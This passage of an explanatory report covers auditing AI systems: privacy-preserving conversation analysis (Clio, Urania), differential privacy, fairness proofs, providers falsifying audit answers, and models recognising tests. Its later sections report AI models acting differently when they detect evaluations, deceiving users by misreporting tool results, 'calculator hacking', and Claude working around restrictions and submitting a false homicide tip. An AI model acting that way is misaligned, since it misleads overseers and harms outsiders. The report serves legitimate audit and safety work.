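That last result is less conclusive than it sounds. At 100 conversations per cluster, the size Tamkin and colleagues assume in their cost estimate, 5,000 conversations make 50 clusters. By the rule of three, finding no private information in 50 clusters is consistent, at 95% confidence, with a true rate of up to about 6%. The judge was also a language model. It was right on 98% of 1,237 test examples, but the researchers had made the private examples by inserting invented details into harmless descriptions,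 and real leaks may look different. The researchers acknowledge that the layers can fail together if the model that writes the descriptions and the model that checks them miss the same kinds of private information.

The size threshold also relies on the accounts in a cluster belonging to different, honest people. An attacker could open many accounts and fill them with conversations like the target's, so that a cluster with only one real user passes the threshold. *CLIOPATRA* (2026) studies how to extract private information from such summaries.

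Tamkin and colleagues have already used Clio to audit Anthropic's *classifiers*, programs that flag conversations which may break its rules. They had Claude rate how worrying each conversation was, then looked for clusters where the ratings and the flags disagreed. The classifiers had often wrongly flagged people who wanted help with a résumé, probably because résumés are full of personal details, and players working out the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons monsters. They had often missed translations of sexually explicit text. An auditor with a fixed list of probes might not have thought to test the Dungeons & Dragons case.

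Clio can't find anything rare, because it discards small clusters. When Anthropic uses Clio to investigate abuse, it drops the size threshold and the final check. The results can then be traced to individual accounts, so only a few authorised staff may see them. The published results also leave out business customers, so they don't cover decisions made when an employer screens applicants with Claude through Anthropic's developer interface.

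### What differential privacy guarantees

Clio's protection depends on how well several models follow instructions, so nobody can calculate how strong it is. *Differential privacy* replaces this with a mathematical limit on how much one record can affect what an organisation publishes. In the definition used by Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Urania*, *x* and *x′* are two datasets that are identical except that one has an extra record. A procedure *M*, which includes some randomness, is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every set of possible results *E*,

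Pr[M(x) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(x′) ∈ E] + δ

and the same holds with *x* and *x′* swapped. A smaller ε means stronger protection, and δ is a tiny allowance for exceptions. With ε = 0.5 and δ = 0, no result can be more than e^0.5, or about 1.65, times as likely with Emily's record in the data as without it. Anyone who reads the result therefore learns little about whether she is in there, whatever else they know about her.

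For a simple count, the organisation gets this guarantee by adding random noise. One person changes the number of approved applicants by at most 1, so the bank draws the noise from a *Laplace distribution* (a symmetrical curve with a sharp peak at zero) with a scale of 1/ε. With ε = 0.5, the scale is 2 and the typical size of the noise (its standard deviation) is √2/ε, or about 2.8 people. The same amount of noise changes the approval rate more in a small group than in a large one.

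| Group size | Approved | Approval rate | Typical shift from the noise | Ordinary chance variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 22 | 44% | 5.7 points | 7.0 points |
| 5,000 | 2,200 | 44% | 0.06 points | 0.7 points |

Suppose the most favoured group has an approval rate of 50%. The ratio is then 0.88, so the bank satisfies the four-fifths rule. In the group of 50, the published ratio falls below 0.8 if the noise is lower than −2, which happens with probability ½ × e^(−2/2), or 18%. In the group of 5,000, the noise would have to be lower than −200, which will never happen in practice. The noise therefore distorts the ratio most for small groups, which are already the hardest to measure.

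Publishing more results makes this worse, because the ε values add up. If the bank spreads its 0.5 equally over ten overlapping breakdowns, the typical noise in each is 28 people, more than half of the small group. The bank can avoid the extra noise if each person appears in only one part of a breakdown, such as one branch, but each part then contains fewer people. Noise can hide disparities like those in the Pymetrics records, which appeared only when each position was examined separately.

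For this reason, the person who calculates the gap should see the exact counts wherever the law allows, and the organisation should add noise only to what it publishes.

### Urania: the same idea with a guarantee

Liu and colleagues at Google rebuilt the Clio approach around differential privacy. Their system, Urania, also starts by turning a summary of each conversation into numbers, but its later steps differ from Clio's.

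1. A differentially private clustering method finds the centre of each cluster, and each conversation joins the nearest one.
2. Urania adds noise to each cluster's size and skips the cluster if the noisy size is below a threshold.
3. For a sample of conversations in each cluster, a model picks up to five keywords apiece from a fixed list of around 200.
4. Urania counts the keywords, adds noise to the counts and keeps the most frequent.
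5. A model writes the cluster's description from those keywords alone.

The last step matters most because the model that writes the description is never given a conversation, so it can't leak one, even if a user has planted instructions telling it to. The total ε is the sum of the ε used for the clustering, the sizes and the keywords, and the privacy guarantee holds whatever the language models output.

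Urania's privacy protections make its descriptions less detailed. If people start using a chatbot for something the keyword list doesn't cover, the description can't mention it, although Liu and colleagues propose ways to build the list privately from the conversations themselves. The noise can also push an empty cluster over the threshold. Urania then describes the cluster with random keywords to avoid revealing that it is empty, so an auditor might see a pattern of use that doesn't exist.

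| | Clio | Urania |
|---|---|---|
| What the description is based on | Summaries of conversations | Noisy keyword counts |
| Evidence for privacy | Tests that found no leak | A proof, for a chosen ε and δ |
| If a model ignores its instructions | Private details may get through | The guarantee still holds |
| Main risk for an auditor | Leaks nobody has noticed | Lost detail and, occasionally, a false cluster |

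*How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses* (Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues, November 2026) reports using Urania to study 2.1 million conversations in which people made or edited images with Google's Gemini. The researchers compared about 800 clusters on 21 yes-or-no features, such as whether the user asked to remove a person from a picture, without looking at any images or prompts. They dropped clusters of fewer than 50 conversations. Their total ε was at most 0.04, so including one conversation could make any result at most about 4% more likely.

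That is very strong protection for one conversation, the unit in Urania's definition. For a person with 100 conversations in the data, the limit would be 100 × 0.04, or 4, and e^4 is about 55. The people who use a service most therefore get the weakest guarantee, unless the organisation limits how many conversations it takes from each person.

Neither system was built to measure unfair decisions. *SHIP* (2026), which compares five methods with formal guarantees, observes that earlier work mostly looks at one attribute at a time and publishes a separate noisy count for each. An auditor who receives the number of applicants in each ethnic group and, separately, the total number approved can't work out the approval rate for any group. To make that possible, the organisation has to count each combination of ethnic group and decision, which again makes the counts smaller.

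### Proving fairness without showing the data

Cryptographers have proposed a way for a bank to prove that its decisions meet a fairness limit while keeping both the model and the applicants secret. The bank first publishes a *commitment*, a short code that fixes the model without revealing it, so the bank can't switch models later. It then produces a *zero-knowledge proof*, which shows an auditor that a statement about hidden data is true and reveals nothing else. For example, the bank could prove that the committed model made these 10,000 decisions and that the gap between the two groups is below 5 points.

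Franzese, Shamsabadi and Haddadi (2024) designed OATH, a system that does this for a model in use. Customers get their answers at close to normal speed, and the auditor later checks a sample of those answers. The sample hardly has to grow as the number of customers increases. OATH worked on neural networks with tens of millions of parameters, far fewer than the language models that now screen résumés have.

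Such a proof can rule out some kinds of cheating. The bank can't show the auditor a fair model and use another for the decisions it has committed to, and it can't misreport the arithmetic. But the proof doesn't cover records the bank leaves out. Suppose the bank approved 60 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women. If it omits 30 of the rejected women from the committed records, the women's approval rate rises to 40 out of 70, or 57%, and the gap shrinks from 20 points to about 3, even though the proof is still valid.

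Applicants can help to close this loophole. If each one gets a signed receipt for the decision, and enough of them check that their decisions appear in the committed log, the bank can't omit many decisions without risking detection. Even with receipts, the proof doesn't show that the recorded incomes or ethnic groups are correct, that a loan officer followed the model's decision, or that the 5-point limit was the right test. If the bank combines data from all its branches before calculating the gap, the proof will certify the combined figure but won't reveal a disparity at any one branch.

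## When the provider or the model can recognise a test

With every probe, the auditor assumes that the system answers as it would answer anyone else who sent the same input. This was a safe assumption in the résumé experiments, because the employers didn't know they were taking part. But a provider usually knows about a regulator's audit in advance, and may even run the interface through which the auditor submits the cases. If the system answers the auditor differently, the gaps and failure rates calculated from those answers don't describe the system that people ordinarily use.

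A provider can break this assumption by treating the auditor's cases differently, on purpose or by accident. Even when the provider is honest, a language model can break it by behaving differently in conversations that look like tests.

### Comparing audit answers with ordinary ones

Internal documents seen by Reuters show that Meta staff tried to make scam advertisements harder for regulators to find in the company's public ad library (Carrier Management, 2025). Meta says it was also removing the ads from its platforms.

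A few false answers can change the verdict of an audit. In an audit of 400 cases split evenly between two groups, each false answer changes one group's approval rate by half a point. Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* that two false answers are therefore enough to hide a gap one point over the limit.

The simplest safeguard is to collect some answers as an ordinary user, or have volunteers collect them, and then include the same cases in the official audit. If the provider falsifies *m* of the *n* audit answers, and the auditor already knows the ordinary answers to *k* of the cases, then

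chance of detection = 1 − (1 − q × m/n)ᵏ

where *q* is the chance that a check case looks like any other case to the provider. With *q* at 0.8 and 50 check cases, the auditor has an 87% chance of catching a provider that falsified 20 of 400 answers. If the provider falsified only two, the chance is 18%.

The formula assumes that the system always gives the same answer to the same input. If it doesn't, the auditor can collect several answers by each route on the same day and compare the two samples with the permutation test used to detect system changes.

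An auditor can't always pose as an ordinary user, for example when a welfare office accepts applications only from real residents. The auditor can instead use the operational record to pick cases that the system decided before anyone announced the audit, resubmit them through the audit interface, and compare the new answers with the logged ones. This works only if the log is genuine and the system hasn't changed since.

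### Using knowledge the provider does not share

*Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues, 2025) describes another way to check the provider's answers. The auditor has a set of cases with known correct answers, which give some idea of how an honest system would answer. If the provider falsifies answers to make two groups look equal, some of those answers will probably be wrong, and the whole set may be less accurate than the auditor expected.

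Suppose a bank's lending model is normally right about 90% of the time, and the auditor has 1,000 past loans with known outcomes. If only 80% of the audit answers are right, the auditor has a reason to investigate. The result doesn't prove that the bank cheated, because the cause could be innocent, such as a distribution shift.

The method also misses small falsifications. If the auditor tolerates accuracy 5 points below the expected level, the bank can give at least 50 false answers undetected. With 500 loans from each group, that is enough to hide a 10-point gap between them. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues calculate limits on how much unfairness a provider can conceal. Those limits apply only if the provider does not know exactly what the auditor expects, since it could otherwise keep its answers consistent with those expectations. An auditor who relies on a well-known public dataset therefore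 has less protection than one who collected the cases privately.

### Hiding the real questions among many others

Godinot and colleagues propose that the provider should answer far more cases than the auditor needs, without learning which ones count.

1. The auditor and the provider agree on a large pool of cases that represents the people who use the system.
2. The provider runs every case through the system and stores the answers. It also sends the auditor a commitment, as in the zero-knowledge proofs, so that it can't change the answers later.
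3. The auditor chooses a random sample from the pool and retrieves only those answers.
4. The auditor calculates the gap from the sample.

The third step uses *private information retrieval*, a way to look up an entry in a database without revealing which entry it is. The auditor sends an encrypted list with a 1 for the wanted case and a 0 for every other case. The encryption lets the provider do arithmetic on the numbers but not read them. The provider multiplies each answer by its number in the list and adds up the results.

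| Case | Stored answer | Auditor's encrypted number | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 (approve) | 0 | 0 |
| Second | 0 (decline) | 0 | 0 |
| Third | 1 (approve) | 1 | 1 |
| Fourth | 1 (approve) | 0 | 0 |
| Sum | | | 1 |

The zeros cancel every answer except the third, so the sum is the answer the auditor wanted. The sum is also encrypted, and only the auditor can read it. The real protocol arranges the answers in a grid to save time. A lookup in a one-gibibyte database takes about 0.12 seconds.

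The encryption prevents the provider from seeing which cases the auditor retrieved, and the commitment lets the auditor check that the stored answers haven't changed. But the provider knows the whole pool and could falsify answers throughout it before committing to them, so the auditor still needs check cases with known ordinary answers.

Godinot and colleagues calculated how much the method would help if a provider tried to hide half of its gap. They used simple models trained on three public datasets, and the auditor retrieved half of each pool. The table shows the chance of detection with 50 check cases.

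| Groups compared | Actual gap | Detection, questions visible | Detection, questions hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reoffending data, by race | 16.4 points | 68% | 90% |
| Reoffending data, by gender | 14.8 points | 44% | 68% |
| Credit card defaults, by gender | 2.8 points | 20% | 36% |
| Hateful posts, by language | 0.8 points | 1.5% | 2.8% |

When detection is unlikely, hiding the questions roughly doubles the chance of detection, but that chance remains small. The last comparison is the hardest because the gap is small and the smaller language group makes up only 8% of the pool.

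The improvement also depends on how cautious the provider is. Doubling the pool doubles the number of false answers required but leaves their share the same, so each check case is no more likely to expose one. Detection improves because the provider can't predict the gap in the auditor's sample and so needs a margin of safety. The figures in the table assume that it removes the entire gap to be safe. A provider willing to risk failing could falsify fewer answers, so the benefit would be smaller. The theorem behind the method shows how many false answers are enough to pass with high probability, but it doesn't show that a provider with fewer would fail.

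The method leaves the model unchanged, but the provider must agree to a pool, answer all of it and run the retrieval software. Godinot and colleagues assume that a regulator can impose these conditions, but a journalist or an outside researcher usually can't.

### Models that distinguish tests from real use

None of these safeguards for providers is designed for a model that changes its behaviour when it recognises a test. Needham and colleagues reported in 2025 that language models can often distinguish evaluations from real use. OpenAI says that models' awareness of being tested has already affected the results of some alignment evaluations, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend.

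In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (OpenAI, 2026), Williams, Sheahan and colleagues used three methods to check whether GPT-5.2 recognised tests. They asked a separate copy of the model whether each completed conversation came from real use or from an evaluation. They also searched the original model's written reasoning for statements that it was being tested for alignment, and for any reasoning about how someone would oversee or grade its work.

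| Source of the conversations | Classified as a test when asked | Reasoning mentions an alignment test | Reasoning about oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real ChatGPT use | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Tests for scheming (secretly working against its developers' aims) | 99.99% | 26.80% | 61.87% |
| Tests for reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored) | 100% | 1.20% | 76.03% |
| SWE-Bench, a public set of programming tasks | 100% | 0% | 29.06% |

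The first column shows that the model can recognise these tests when asked, but not that it does so while working on a task. The other two columns are closer to what an auditor needs to know, though their figures could be too low if the model doesn't write down everything that affects its answer. None of the tests was a hiring or triage audit, so these results don't show how often a model would recognise a matched pair of résumés as a test.

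If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, invented scenarios will make it look safer than it is. Suppose a chatbot gives dangerous advice in 2% of real conversations but in only 0.5% of the ones it recognises as tests. If it recognises 90% of the auditor's probes, the measured rate will be about 0.65%:

0.9 × 0.5% + 0.1 × 2% = 0.65%

Sending more probes won't correct this, because it only makes the estimate of the wrong number more precise. Matched-pair tests have the same problem if the model treats groups more equally when it recognises the test. Two equally artificial résumés could then get the same answer even though two real ones would get different answers.

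A failure in a recognisable test is still worth investigating, but the failure rate is a poor estimate of the rate in real use, especially if the test cases were chosen for their difficulty. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), for example, describes a test for gender stereotypes that varies the user's name across more than 600 prompts. OpenAI considers these prompts about ten times as difficult as ordinary use and therefore divides the result by ten. The prompts come from situations where an older model, GPT-4o-mini, was often biased, so the same divisor may not suit a newer model.

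### Tests built from real conversations

Realistic detail, which changed the measured gaps in the hiring tests, may also make a probe harder to recognise. Probes built from real conversations may be harder still to recognise. In December 2025, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.2 Thinking had been deceptive in 1.6% of real traffic, for instance by misreporting what a tool had returned. Automated monitors produced this figure by reading the model's reasoning during a trial with some users before the full release. Such a trial measures real use directly, but it exposes people to the model before the developer knows how it behaves.

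Williams and colleagues avoid this by using the new model to replay old conversations. They keep the case the same and change the model, whereas the earlier replays in hiring changed the applicant or the job.

1. Take a random sample of recent conversations with the previous model, after software has removed account details and other identifying information.
2. Cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages.
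3. Have the new model write the next reply.
4. Search the replies automatically for new kinds of misbehaviour, and count the known kinds.
5. After release, count them again in real traffic, using the same grading instructions, and compare.

The study used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. GPT-5.2 classified 5.12% of the replayed conversations as tests, compared with 5.38% of the real ones. This is good evidence that the method removes most signs of a test, at least for ordinary chat.

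In the main trial of OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), researchers forecast the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour for GPT-5.4. They fixed these forecasts before looking at the real rates, although they had updated their software after the model's release. They also made forecasts for earlier models in hindsight. Across all of these forecasts, the typical error was a factor of 1.5, which means a forecast of about 15 or 7 for misbehaviour that occurs in 10 of every 100,000 replies.

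The replays were much better than OpenAI's usual test of difficult prompts at predicting whether a problem would become more or less common. In the 13 comparable cases where the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the replays predicted the direction correctly 12 times and the difficult prompts 7 times.

A much simpler forecast, which assumed that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model, did almost as well on GPT-5.4. The replays were more accurate for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, but not on average. They were more accurate for 8 of the 11 kinds whose rates changed most. Those are the changes a developer most wants to know about, but nobody can tell in advance which rates will change, so this last comparison makes the method look somewhat better than it is.

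The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a web browser as a calculator but acts as if it had done a search. The researchers predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high, because the simulated service didn't match the real one closely enough. Williams and colleagues estimate that without this mismatch, their largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. In a retrospective test, the automatic search found calculator hacking in GPT-5.1, where it first appeared. This is encouraging, but the result covers only one problem, and a fairly common one.

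### What replayed conversations leave out

Rare failures are unlikely to turn up in a replay. If a model does something catastrophic once in ten million conversations, a replay of one million has about a 10% chance of including a case. OpenAI doesn't expect its experiments to measure anything that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages, and recommends adversarial tests for these rarer failures.

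The sample also left out business customers, conversations with attached files, and users who don't let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. A hiring tool built on GPT-5.4 would therefore need a separate replay using its own records. People may also use a new model differently from the old one, especially if it can do new things, so old conversations can become a poor guide.

Outside auditors rarely get private conversations. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, examine whether public conversations could replace them. The OpenAI team replayed 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a collection from 2023 and 2024 whose users had agreed to publication. The forecasts were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. Forecasts based on WildChat correctly identified which of two models would misbehave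 less 63.9% of the time.

That is better than guessing but too weak a basis for deciding whether a model is safe. It may also work less well for other companies' models, since the WildChat conversations all come from older versions of ChatGPT. An outside auditor can use public data to choose what to investigate, then ask the provider for a replay on private data.

### The cost of realism

Realistic tests become riskier when a model can take actions as well as answer questions. In July 2026, Anthropic asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. One page belonged to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, and on 18 July the model filled in a form there, indicating that it might have information about a case. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the tip was marked as spam in the site's records,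 so nobody forwarded it to the police.

Anthropic told Philadelphia police about the false homicide tip on 7 October, 81 days after their website received it, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026). Two days later, Anthropic published a report on this and other unintended actions during evaluations and internal use. In one case, a model submitted forms to a government website when it should have stopped before submitting them. In most cases, Claude couldn't complete a task as given and worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic notified the government agencies involved and said it was changing its training to make such behaviour less likely.

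*Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic cut off live web access for its internal evaluations. This protects outsiders from the tests, but it also makes the tests less like real use and may make them easier for a model to recognise.

Another option is to let the model act but block dangerous steps. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a program that watches for attempts to escape a test environment and for unexpected internet access. The program blocks the action before it takes effect, ends the task and alerts a person. It might not stop a model from submitting a false tip through an online form in a test where web access is intended, because filling in a form can be a normal part of the task.

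Simulated tools may offer a better compromise. Williams and colleagues used about 120,000 programming sessions by OpenAI staff and had a second model imitate the tools' responses, so that the model under test couldn't damage real systems. They showed another model pairs of sessions, one real and one simulated, and asked it to pick the real one. With basic simulation, it picked the simulated session 11.6% of the time. When the simulator also had the original session, the code as it was at the time, examples of past tool responses and read-only access to network services, the error rate rose to 49.5%, about the rate expected from random guessing.

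The result covers only programming at one company, and the judge was also a language model. But an auditor of any system that sends messages, files reports or makes payments could use the same approach, with realistic inputs and a simulated recipient for every action that would affect someone outside the test.
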